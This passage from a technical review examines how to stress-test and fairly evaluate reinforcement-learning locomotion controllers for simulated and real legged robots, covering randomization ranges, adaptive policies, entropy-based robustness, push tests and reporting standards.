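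The policies were trained with a body mass of 27 kg and tested on simulated stairs with masses from 22 to 65 kg. ERFI-50's success rate was on average 53% higher than RFI's. ERFI-50 often came close to, and sometimes exceeded, the success rate of a policy trained with extensive randomization and a learned model of the motors. Constant torques alone did about as well as ERFI-50, so they probably provide most of the benefit when the mass changes.

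A later comparison on TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, was less favourable. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of training. Their own method adds torques generated by a small neural network with random weights that change every episode. These torques depend on the robot's state, as the effects of real modelling errors do.

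| Training | Success within the randomization ranges | Success with ranges 10% wider | Speed with added joint springs (target 0.8 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% | 0.00 m/s |
| Extended random force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% | 0.06 m/s |
| Random networks | 99.7% | 98.4% | 0.36 m/s |

The random-network policies did better than the domain-randomized policies in the first two tests, even though those tests included pushes and sensor noise that only the domain-randomized policies had trained with. None of the policies had trained with springs in the joints, and the domain-randomized policies did worst when these were added. The ranking was the same on the real robot. When it walked on a soft gym mat with heavier feet and extra batteries, all the domain-randomized policies fell, some of the force-injection policies finished, and all the random-network policies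 finished. The size of the differences is uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

### When the range is too wide

As with varied delays, a policy that can't tell which floor it is on has to compromise. By the slip rule, a leg can lean 22 degrees at push-off without slipping when friction is 0.4, but only 3 degrees when friction is 0.05. Lowering the minimum friction in training from 0.4 to 0.05 therefore favours very short steps, even on floors with plenty of grip.

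Packer and colleagues saw such a change in their half-cheetahs, where policies trained on the extreme version took shorter, stiffer, twitching strides that made them slower but harder to topple. Random forces can have a similar effect. When Campanaro and colleagues applied forces of more than 5 N and torques of more than 3 N·m directly to ANYmal's body, the robot learned to bounce on all four legs at once. This gait withstood disturbances but wasted energy, so they restricted the random torques to the joints.

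Cha and colleagues measured the trade-off by training their humanoid with three sets of ranges. These also differed in damping, delay and motor strength.

| Variation in mass and friction | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|
| ±20% | 0.35 m/s |
| ±40% | 0.20 m/s |
| ±60% | 0.27 m/s |

The test used default physics, but in a different simulator from the one used for training. The narrowest range may have done worst because it exposed the policy to too little variation to cope even with a new simulator. Sideways speed and turning barely depended on the range, so how much a wide range reduces performance also varies with the task.

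The most extreme result comes from TRON 1, a 19 kg two-legged robot. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared training on a narrow range (payloads up to 3 kg, friction of at least 0.4) with training on a wide one (payloads up to 20 kg, friction of at least 0.05). The robot trained on the wide range was the one that walked on its knees. Its success rate was 0% both with a 15 kg payload and on a floor with a friction of 0.25, although both conditions were within its training range. However, Dai and colleagues counted the crouched gait itself as a failure, so the robot may have stayed balanced.

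Adding variation gradually or later in training can limit the damage. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) starts with no variation, widens the ranges by 1% of their final size after each episode in which the robot stays up and tracks its target speed, and narrows them by the same amount after any other episode. As with the terrain curricula, progress stalls when the robot fails half the time. *HuMBLE* trains its humanoids on flat ground first and adds rough terrain only halfway through, to preserve the style of the gait. The rough terrain also corrected a Unitree G1's overly stiff ankles, so more variation doesn't always make movement more cautious.

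Increasing the randomization gradually makes learning easier, but the finished policy still has to handle the whole range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also warns that implausible combinations of properties can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) notes that heavy randomization can do worse than milder randomization of the right properties.

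### Policies that infer the body as they move

An adaptive policy can avoid some of this compromise by estimating the current conditions and adjusting its gait to them. RL² policies learn to do this from reward alone, which may be why they are hard to train. Narayanaswami and colleagues describe *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017) as using a separate program to estimate properties such as mass and pass them to the policy as extra inputs.

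Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), from 2021, uses a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarizes the conditions. In a common version of this scheme, one network calculates $z$ in simulation from the true mass, friction and other hidden quantities. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from recent sensor readings and commands, by minimizing

$$\left\| z_{\text{estimated}} - z_{\text{true}} \right\|^2.$$

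The real robot uses only the second network. For example, if the robot's feet slide further than its commands should have moved them, the estimate can shift towards a slippery floor and the policy can shorten its steps. The weights of both networks stay fixed, so this still counts as testing a frozen policy.

Dai and colleagues trained an RMA policy on the same wide range that had produced the knee-walking gait. They also tested two methods that use about 30 minutes of data from the new condition. The first, system identification, estimates the payload and friction from the data, then trains a policy in a simulator with those values. The second, their own method, adjusts a neural-network simulator to the data, then continues training the narrow-range policy inside it. The table gives success rates in simulation over three training runs.

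| Method | 15 kg payload | Friction of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide randomization | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RMA on the wide range | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| System identification | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Adjusted neural simulator | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The RMA result is strong evidence that the wide range itself didn't make upright walking impossible. But RMA's success rate with the payload had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across training runs, and Dai and colleagues still found its gait conservative. System identification failed on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25.

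Better data might prevent such errors. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) trains a policy to move the robot in ways that reveal its body's properties. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) chooses the commands that should make the recorded data most informative.

EPOpt can also narrow its range as data arrive. It gives each set of properties $\xi$ a new weight according to how well it predicts the recorded movement:

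$$p(\xi \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\xi)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \xi).$$

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated hopper whose mass and friction were far from the likely values in the initial distribution. Five episodes on that hopper were enough to find a policy that made it hop without falling. The correction works less well if the initial distribution gives the true values almost no probability.

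The last two methods in the TRON 1 table retrain for the new condition, so their success rates measure how well a robot can be prepared for a known problem, not how well a finished controller handles an unexpected one. On the real TRON 1, the narrow-range policy failed all five trials with the payload and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. After half an hour of data collection for each condition and further training in the neural simulator, it succeeded in four trials with the payload and all five on the oil.

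## Why are some policies robust without training for it?

A policy trained only in the nominal environment can still tolerate disturbances if its training rewards random actions or regular movement, or if the robot is hard to tip over. In tests by You et al., simulated robots with 50% more mass kept 80% of their return when training had included a reward for predictable movement, compared with 73% without it. Few studies compare such gains with those from training on disturbances.

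### How random actions can help

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its commands, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this entropy bonus. SAC is the best-known algorithm of this kind. A policy trained with it gets the bonus only by varying its commands, so it has to learn movements that still work when a command is somewhat wrong. The resulting errors also give it practice at recovering, as diverse starting states and *DeepMimic*'s exploration noise may do.

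A simple model shows which movements the entropy bonus favours. Suppose the expected future return of a command $a$ is $Q^* - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(a-a^*)^2$, where $a^*$ is the best command and a large $c$ means that small errors reduce the return a lot. Choosing commands at random around $a^*$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, lowers the expected return by $\tfrac{1}{2}c\sigma^2$ and adds a bonus of $\alpha\log\sigma$, plus a constant. The total is largest when $\sigma^2 = \alpha/c$, so the policy varies its commands more where errors have less effect on the return.

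The bonus can also change which movement is best. When each movement uses its best $\sigma$, a forgiving movement gains $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\log(c_1/c_2)$ over a delicate one, where $c_1$ is the delicate movement's constant and $c_2$ the forgiving one's. Suppose the delicate movement is worth 10 with $c_1 = 400$, and the forgiving one is worth 9 with $c_2 = 4$. At $\alpha = 1$ the gain is 2.3, which is more than the difference of 1, so the forgiving movement has the higher total. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the gain is only 0.23, so the delicate movement does.

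### The theorem and its limits

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume that every reward is positive and that transitions are random, with finite entropy. Training must also use a "pessimistic" reward in place of the ordinary one:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

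The logarithm penalizes low rewards heavily, and the second term favours states where the outcome is already uncertain. An adversary may then replace the transition rule $P$ with any $\tilde P$ that stays within a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \iint \frac{P(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde P(s'\mid s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'\right] \le \epsilon.$$

A change is expensive if it makes a normally likely outcome rare. The adversary can spend the budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With $\alpha = 1$, the proof's steps give

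$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge \log T + J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P, \bar r) - \epsilon.$$

The published inequality leaves out the $-\epsilon$, but the bound is not valid without it. If every step earned the same reward, changing the physics could not affect the return, yet the published bound would rise with the policy's entropy and exceed that return. For a fixed budget, omitting the term doesn't change which policy maximizes the bound.

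The guarantee is weak for long episodes. To cover even the unchanged simulator, the budget must be at least the total entropy of actions and transitions. If it exceeds that total by 0.01 per step, the excess reaches 10 over 1,000 steps, which multiplies the guaranteed return by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

The set of permitted changes also fits the usual stress tests poorly. In one of the paper's examples, the next state follows a bell curve, and the adversary shifts its centre by $\beta$. By the paper's calculation, the penalty for this shift is $\beta^2/2$ plus a constant if the adversary also makes the outcome more random, and infinite if it doesn't. A heavier torso causes the second kind of shift, because it changes where the body goes without making its movement more random.

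MuJoCo violates the theorem's assumptions because it calculates a single next state for each state and command, and the entropy of a single outcome is minus infinity on a continuous scale. Standard SAC also maximizes the ordinary reward, not its logarithm. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some robustness from entropy, but it doesn't guarantee that a hopper trained with SAC will carry 20% more weight.

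### Tests of the entropy bonus

The clearest experiments by Eysenbach and Levine use robot arms. In one, an arm pushes a puck to a goal, and the test adds an obstacle. The policy trained with little or no entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes, some of which still worked. When the researchers instead moved the puck mid-episode, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient withstood the larger displacements.

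Choosing randomly among routes is less useful to a legged robot, which rarely has several separate ways to take its next step. Random actions during training more plausibly help by giving the robot practice at correcting small errors. That benefit should remain if the tester turns off the randomness and uses the policy's average command.

Another explanation is that training can end near a flat peak of the return, where small changes to the network's parameters lower the return only slightly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof by Lee and Yoon that, under several assumptions, such a policy also tolerates small changes to its actions. One is that small parameter changes can shift the actions in any direction, so that tolerating the parameter changes means tolerating the resulting changes in action.

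Entropy may help training find flat peaks. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy settings, then added noise to the policies' sensor readings. Entropy made the policies more robust, as measured by the relative rise in cost. They linked this robustness to measures of the network's complexity, including one related to flatness. However, the tasks involved chaotic systems, not walking robots.

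### When randomness gets in the way

An entropy bonus can steer a policy away from movements that leave little room for error. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with commands between −1 and 1. The policy first chooses between two situations. In the good one, a command between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other command loses 20. In the bad one, every command loses 1.

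Commands spread evenly over a range of width $w$ have entropy $\log w$. With $\alpha = 1$, the good situation is therefore worth about $1 + \log 0.2 = -0.61$ and the bad one $-1 + \log 2 = -0.31$. SAC learned to choose the bad situation, while PPO chose the good one.

The same problem appeared in more realistic simulations. Over five seeds, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a small four-legged robot. It did better on Hopper, where at one point in training the entropy bonus favoured a risky forward lean over steadier poses, and this led to a better gait. These experiments did not stress-test the policies, so they show that the entropy bonus can hurt learning, but not how robust the resulting policies were.

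### Rewards for predictable movement

The two methods by You and colleagues reward regular movement. Both build on SAC and first compress each state $s_t$ into a shorter description $z_t$. Maximum Total Correlation RL then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \alpha\,\mathcal{C}(z_1;a_1;\ldots;a_{T-1};z_T).$$

The total correlation $\mathcal{C}$ is the information saved by describing the whole episode at once instead of each part separately. For example, if each of four steps is equally likely to be left or right, describing them separately takes 4 bits. If the steps always alternate, the first determines the rest, so 1 bit describes all four and the total correlation is 3 bits.

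Trajectory Entropy RL penalizes the information still needed to describe the actions once the states are known:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T}).$$

Neither quantity is practical to calculate directly, so each method trains prediction networks $q$ alongside the policy and pays a bonus at every step:

| Method | Bonus per step | What earns it |
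|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | $\alpha\left[\log\dfrac{q(z_{t+1}\mid\text{past})}{f(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})} + \log\dfrac{q(a_t\mid\text{past})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$ | states and actions that follow from recent history |
| Trajectory entropy | $\alpha\log q(a_t\mid z_t,z_{t+1},a_{t-1})$ | actions that follow from the previous action and the two neighbouring states |

Here $f$ is the network that compresses the states. The first bonus accounts for the policy's randomness by dividing by $\pi$. The second penalizes that randomness, but with a weight of only 0.00001 or 0.0001. Both methods keep SAC's entropy bonus, so they can produce a regular rhythm with some random variation around it.

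A policy with a regular rhythm should react less to small errors in its sensor readings, but neither study tests whether the policy can break that rhythm after a push.

You et al. report what share of its normal return each method kept on six standing and locomotion tasks. RPC, an earlier method, limits how much state information the policy uses.

| Disturbance | Trajectory entropy | RPC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
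| Mass × 0.5 | 75.5% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| Mass × 0.75 | 93.5% | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| Mass × 1.25 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Mass × 1.5 | 80.3% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Command noise 0.10 | 98.6% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Command noise 0.30 | 90.1% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Reading noise 0.04 | 92.9% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Reading noise 0.10 | 78.8% | 79.9% | 77.7% |

The advantage over SAC is 2 to 7 percentage points when mass changes, but only about 1 point under the strongest noise of either kind, where RPC does slightly better. The paper gives no margins of error for these shares, so differences of a point may be due to chance. It also describes the first test sometimes as a change in mass and sometimes as a change in gravity. These are different tests, because scaling gravity would change the robot's weight but not its inertia.

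As with noisy readings, most of the gap in normalized scores existed before the disturbance. With 50% more mass, the new method scores about 0.80 and SAC about 0.58, but only about a quarter of that gap comes from differences in how much of its original return each method keeps under the added mass.

The total-correlation study avoids this problem on its standing task, where the new method and SAC scored nearly the same without disturbance. You et al. found that the new method did better than SAC on this task under noise and under large changes in mass. Requiring more predictable movement on the same task improved robustness further without lowering the score in normal conditions.

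The gain was smaller on other tasks. On a running cheetah, the method did better than SAC when commands were noisy or the mass changed, but not when readings were noisy. It also had no general advantage with noisy readings on eight robot-arm tasks, and on one of them SAC succeeded in 46% of trials, compared with 29% for the method.

### Bodies that are hard to tip over

A body is passively stable if its mechanics alone return it to balance after a small disturbance. A rigid body standing on flat ground tips over only when its centre of mass passes beyond its feet. If the centre is at height $h$ and a horizontal distance $w$ from the edge of support, this happens at a tilt of

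$$\theta = \arctan(w/h).$$

A low, wide body may survive a push even if its policy does nothing useful. A robot with its centre of mass 0.5 m high and its feet 1 m apart can tilt 45 degrees before it tips over, while one with its centre of mass 1 m above a foot 0.2 m long can tilt only about 6 degrees.

HalfCheetah has a leg at each end of a long torso, and it can't fall sideways because it moves in a plane. Zouitine and colleagues call it "inherently well-balanced", even when its mass or friction changes. They suggest this is one reason domain randomization matched M2TD3's worst-case return on HalfCheetah, since a body that rarely loses its balance needs less training for the worst case.

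Their own results limit this explanation. A stable body may prevent falls, but the policy can still run badly or backwards. Standard TD3, trained only on the default HalfCheetah, averaged 2,351 across the changed bodies and floors, 38% of domain randomization's 6,170, and its worst-case return was −546. On Walker2d, which has a less stable body, TD3 reached 64% of domain randomization's average.

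To help separate the body's contribution from the policy's, a tester could repeat each push with the joints holding a fixed standing pose. If the robot stayed up just as often as it did with the policy, the test would measure mainly the body. This works only for a standing robot, because a running robot depends on its policy to place its feet.

### Comparison with explicit robust training

The best direct comparison with methods trained on disturbances comes from Eysenbach and Levine, since neither study by You and colleagues includes such a method. They changed the masses of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d and compared maximum-entropy policies with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, the methods in which an adversary interferes with the motor commands. Over five seeds, maximum-entropy policies with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well as the adversarial methods.

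Part of that result could come from the learning algorithm, since the entropy method used SAC and the adversarial methods used the older DDPG. The researchers therefore gave the adversarial methods larger networks, more exploration or a second value network. None of these changes helped much overall, but with a larger network, PR-MDP became the best method on Hopper when the mass increased a lot. The entropy method can thus perform comparably to one kind of adversarial training, though not in every test condition.

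The robust version of SAC in *DR-SAC* also had only a small lead over the standard one on HalfCheetah.

Training on the test range itself has a much larger effect in RRLS. Domain randomization's average return was 1.6 times TD3's on Walker2d and 2.3 to 2.9 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. TD3 was trained with random command errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so noise during training was not enough to close the gap. But TD3 has no entropy bonus, and Zouitine and colleagues didn't test SAC, so we don't know how much of the gap an entropy bonus or a reward for predictable movement would close. Measuring this would mean training SAC with several entropy coefficients, with and without the predictability bonus, and running the policies on the same grid as domain randomization.

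## Is failing a stress test proof of incompetence?

A failed stress test is strong evidence of a missing skill if another controller passes it with the same body, sensors and disturbance. Without such a comparison, the task may have been too hard. A pass is also ambiguous, because the controller may have been trained on the test or may ignore the signals that the test disturbs.

### A practised path or a skill of balance

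A controller that can balance produces useful commands in many states around its normal gait, while a trajectory-centric one does so only along the path it practised. Both earn the same return until something disturbs them, so failure after a small disturbance suggests that the controller learned only the trajectory. In a 2017 example from Rajeswaran and colleagues, a simulated swimmer could not turn back after a change of heading, although its body and surroundings stayed the same.

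A fair return doesn't even require the robot to sense its balance. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint along a fixed wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i.$$

The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it pushes. A spring-like controller at each joint follows the wave, but nothing responds to the torso's tilt, height or speed. These oscillators scored 2,400 on HalfCheetah and 1,235 on Ant. PPO scored lower, at 1,770 and 796, and SAC scored much higher, at 10,538 and 4,514. On Hopper, the oscillators scored 1,241, only slightly more than the score for standing still.

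Random pushes lowered the oscillators' scores. A push test can therefore detect the absence of a skill that the ordinary return doesn't measure.

### Was success possible?

A floor can be too slippery for any gait. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) note in *Contextualize Me* that changing a simulator's physics can lower the best achievable return and, in extreme cases, make the task impossible.

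An adversary that is rewarded only for the policy's failure may seek out such cases. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), an adversary of this kind could defeat a maze-solving policy by walling off the goal. The paper's remedy is to train a second policy $\pi_2$ in the same environments and reward the adversary for the difference, called regret:

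$$\text{regret}(\xi) = J(\pi_2;\xi) - J(\pi_1;\xi).$$

If both policies fail equally in condition $\xi$, the regret is zero, so impossible mazes earn the adversary nothing.

A tester can make the same comparison. The hoppers that fell when their torso mass changed were failing at a possible task, because a policy trained on varied bodies could hop at almost every mass tested. One success proves that a task is possible, but if every controller fails, a better one might still succeed.

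Physics can sometimes settle the question. Suppose a push gives a standing robot a speed $v$, and its centre of mass is at height $h$. In a simple model that ignores swinging arms and hips, the robot can stop without stepping only if its feet extend at least

$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

beyond its centre of mass in the direction of the push. With $h = 0.9$ m and 10 cm of foot in that direction, the limit is 0.33 m/s. Falling after a 1 m/s push would then be no sign of incompetence if the test forbids steps.

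Whether a controller falls also depends on how it is allowed to recover. *iGPC* (2026) pushed a simulated humanoid standing near a rail, changing its velocity by 2.0 to 2.5 m/s. A policy that used only its legs fell in 94 of 512 trials, and one that could grab the rail fell in 25. Both policies faced matching pushes, so at least 69 of the 94 falls were avoidable with the rail. The result doesn't show that a better legs-only policy could have avoided them.

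### Scores relative to a specialist

Even a possible task may be harder than the original. A specialist, meaning a policy trained in the test condition itself, gives an estimate of how much return is achievable there:

$$\text{specialist-normalized score}(\pi;\xi) = \frac{J(\pi;\xi)}{J(\pi_\xi^{\text{specialist}};\xi)}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Return of controller A | Return of specialist | Normalized score |
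|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1.00 |
| Heavier torso | 2,400 | 2,500 | 0.96 |
| Slippery floor | 2,400 | 3,400 | 0.71 |
| Almost frictionless floor | 240 | 300 | 0.80 |

Controller A loses 1,200 points, a third of its return, both with the heavier torso and on the slippery floor. The harder task accounts for 1,100 of those points with the heavier torso, while A's own shortcomings account for 1,000 of them on the slippery floor. On the almost frictionless floor, both controllers fall early, so the score of 0.80 is misleading without the raw returns. Where returns can be negative, as on HalfCheetah, the tester should subtract the return of random motor commands from both controllers' returns before computing the score.

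Benjamins and colleagues measure the difference between the two returns, which they call the optimality gap. They warn that a specialist may perform below the best possible level, which would make the tested controller look better than it is.

A specialist also has an unfair advantage because it trains for one known condition and doesn't have to compromise between several. Benjamins and colleagues trained one general policy to balance poles of 64 different lengths and compared it with 64 specialists. The general policy's typical score was at least 30 points lower, and it completed about 40% fewer episodes.

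A second reference policy can help separate lack of information from lack of skill. Suppose a policy trained on many floors without being told their friction earns 2,600 on the slippery floor in the invented example. Controller A then scores 200 points less than a policy can earn without being told the friction. The other 800 points of its shortfall may come from not knowing the friction, although a policy with memory might recover some of those points by inferring it.

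The most exact reference is a task with a known optimum. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, choose the best policy and its cost first, then construct a task to match. In a one-dimensional example of their construction, a deviation $s$ grows unless a command $a$ corrects it:

$$\dot s = \tfrac14 s + a, \qquad \text{cost per second} = \tfrac12 s^2 + a^2.$$

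The best command is $a = -s$, and the lowest total cost from a starting deviation $s_0$ is $s_0^2$. A learned controller with a cost of $1.3\,s_0^2$ is therefore exactly 30% above the optimum. The paper applies the method to robot arms, vehicles and quadrotors, so tests of legged robots must still rely on specialists.

### What if nobody asked for robustness?

Training in one undisturbed simulator doesn't reward a policy for surviving pushes, so a policy that falls when pushed may have done exactly what its designers specified. Rajeswaran and colleagues partly agree. They describe the researcher's choices of starting states and reward as "assumptions about the world or prescriptions about the required behavior". Their walkers resisted pushes better when trained from varied starting states, so the learning method could produce better controllers.

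This defence means the learning algorithm isn't to blame, but the controller still can't balance after a push. It also means the original return was never evidence of a general ability to walk. Equal training conditions are necessary for a fair comparison of algorithms, but not for a buyer choosing between finished controllers, who only needs to know which one stays up.

The specification doesn't fully determine what a policy learns, either; the controller that training starts from also matters. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two controllers for the MIT Humanoid with the same rewards, commands and disturbances. The one that used only a neural network learned to shake the robot's ankles rapidly and glide across the floor by exploiting the simulated contact. The other, which added a network's corrections to a controller that plans from a physics model, learned to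 take proper steps.

### Unrealistic disturbances

As with the adversarial attacks on sensor readings, an implausible disturbance can still show what a policy depends on. Raffin and colleagues disturbed a single input of their trained policies by adding noise or fixing it at 0 or 5. SAC's score dropped quickly, but SAC policies trained with noise on that input were much more robust, so the original policies had learned to depend on an input they didn't need for a good score.

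The weakness found in sensor tests may not be the one that matters on a real robot. On a cat-sized robot with springs in its joints, SAC's speed dropped from 0.81 m/s in simulation to 0.04 m/s on the real robot, while the oscillators' speed dropped from 0.55 to 0.36 m/s. Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to rapidly changing commands, which they didn't examine in their sensor tests.

Testers can avoid the objection by using recorded disturbances. Park, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion*, based the strength and timing of their pushes on those that Lee, Lee and colleagues had given 29 walking volunteers in 2015. They pushed a simulated 72 kg biped 10,000 times at each of four levels of crouching and measured how far it strayed from its path. Learned policies were as robust as the human walkers, while an older engineered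 controller had been less so. The human results make it plausible that a body of this size can withstand such pushes.

### Learned and model-based controllers under the same pushes

Model predictive control (MPC) is the usual engineered alternative to a learned policy. At each step, it uses a physics model to plan a short stretch of movement, carries out the first command, and plans again. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared MPC with a PPO policy on a simulated Unitree Go1 walking at 0.5 m/s. Akki and Chen increased the force on the robot until a part other than its feet touched the ground.

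| Direction of push | Limit with PPO | Limit with MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 520 N | 260 N |
| Backward | 950 N | 330 N |
| Sideways (+y) | 210 N | 290 N |
| Sideways (−y) | 250 N | 340 N |

PPO handled pushes along the direction of travel better than MPC but handled sideways pushes worse, so each controller failed under some pushes that the same robot could survive with the other. After the torso touched the ground, MPC could get the robot walking again, while PPO struggled to recover. PPO covered less distance on slippery and uneven ground, but Akki and Chen didn't test MPC on either, so those results don't show which controller is better there.

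The comparison is limited because the MPC planner used the test simulator itself as its model, which was more accurate than the model it would have on a real robot. It is also unclear how long the strongest pushes lasted. Akki and Chen give 0.2 seconds for a separate test at 150 N. If the 950 N push lasted as long, it would be enough to change the 12 kg robot's velocity by 15.8 m/s, which is hard to believe. The push limits are therefore more useful for comparing the two controllers than as absolute values.

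*Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) tested controllers on a simulated six-legged robot by suddenly changing its sideways velocity every second. Model predictive control (MPC) did worst, tolerating changes of up to 0.112 m/s, compared with 0.201 m/s for a basic learned policy and 0.803 m/s for the paper's own learned policy. The gap between the two learned policies was much larger than that between the basic one and MPC, so the training method mattered more than whether the controller was learned.

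In tests of MPC on uneven ground by Jeon and colleagues, the planner used the wrong ground height and the humanoid fell almost immediately. The version with learned corrections crossed the same ground, although it had been trained only on flat floors.

An MPC controller's performance also depends on its settings, so a single controller isn't a fixed standard for model-based control. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a simulated Unitree G1 settled sooner after sideways pushes and a twist when its planner used learned settings. The paper reports this result for one fixed sequence of disturbances.

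### What does a pass show?

A stress test can become another narrow benchmark if designers train on the disturbances it uses. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker under three fixed conditions. The walker's average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of results, was 114 under those conditions, but it dropped to −48 under conditions above the training range and −10 below it. Testing only on the three training conditions would have made the controller look robust.

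Training on a few more conditions may not be enough for a policy to generalize. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that, in a video game with randomly generated levels, good generalization required far more training levels than earlier studies had used. The number needed for walking may differ, but a walking policy can also memorize a short list of disturbances.

A controller can also pass for reasons unrelated to skill. The oscillators received no sensor readings, so sensor faults could not affect them and they kept their full score in every sensor test. Passing those tests is not evidence that they can balance with faulty sensors.

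How a robot recovers can be more informative than whether it passes. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, a simulated humanoid responded to pushes of 50 to 100 N with its ankles, 100 to 200 N with its hips, and 200 to 300 N by stepping. Above 300 N, it braced itself with its hands. This graded response is better evidence of a balance skill than survival at one force, although the designers had built balance principles into the reward.

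### What a stress-test report should contain

A useful report would let readers distinguish an impossible task, a poor controller and a lucky result. It should include:

- **Undisclosed disturbances.** Besides hiding some disturbances until the policy is final, testers should fix the pass criteria in advance. *Hold Before You Step* (2026), a study of engineered humanoid controllers, required its new method to recover in at most 4 fewer of 80 runs than the baseline while taking at most 80% as many steps. The method recovered in 65 runs, against 62 for the baseline, with half the steps.
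- **Ranges.** Readers need the training and test ranges side by side, in physical units, with the duration, direction and timing of each push. They also need a definition of failure. *iGPC* counts a fall when the knee, pelvis, torso or head presses on the ground with more than 10 N for three control steps in a row.
- **Seeds.** By the same arithmetic as for rare falls, if one training run in ten produces a fragile policy, a 95% chance of seeing one takes 29 runs. Every run's result should appear, because, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows, common confidence intervals can miss the true mean when a few results are extreme. Occasional falls produce such results.
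- **A reference controller.** A specialist for each condition and a well-tuned engineered controller would show what the body can do. The report should state what information each one receives and who tuned it. *Hold Before You Step* discloses that it used its own versions of rival stepping rules and didn't test learned policies.
- **Full failure curves.** One success rate hides where a controller starts to fail. *LocoWM* (2026) pushed a load-carrying robot with different forces from different directions and mapped how often it kept its load. It also plots the force at which each method's success rate drops to 50% in each direction. All the methods tolerated stronger pushes from the side than from the front or back, whereas the six-legged robot was weakest sideways.
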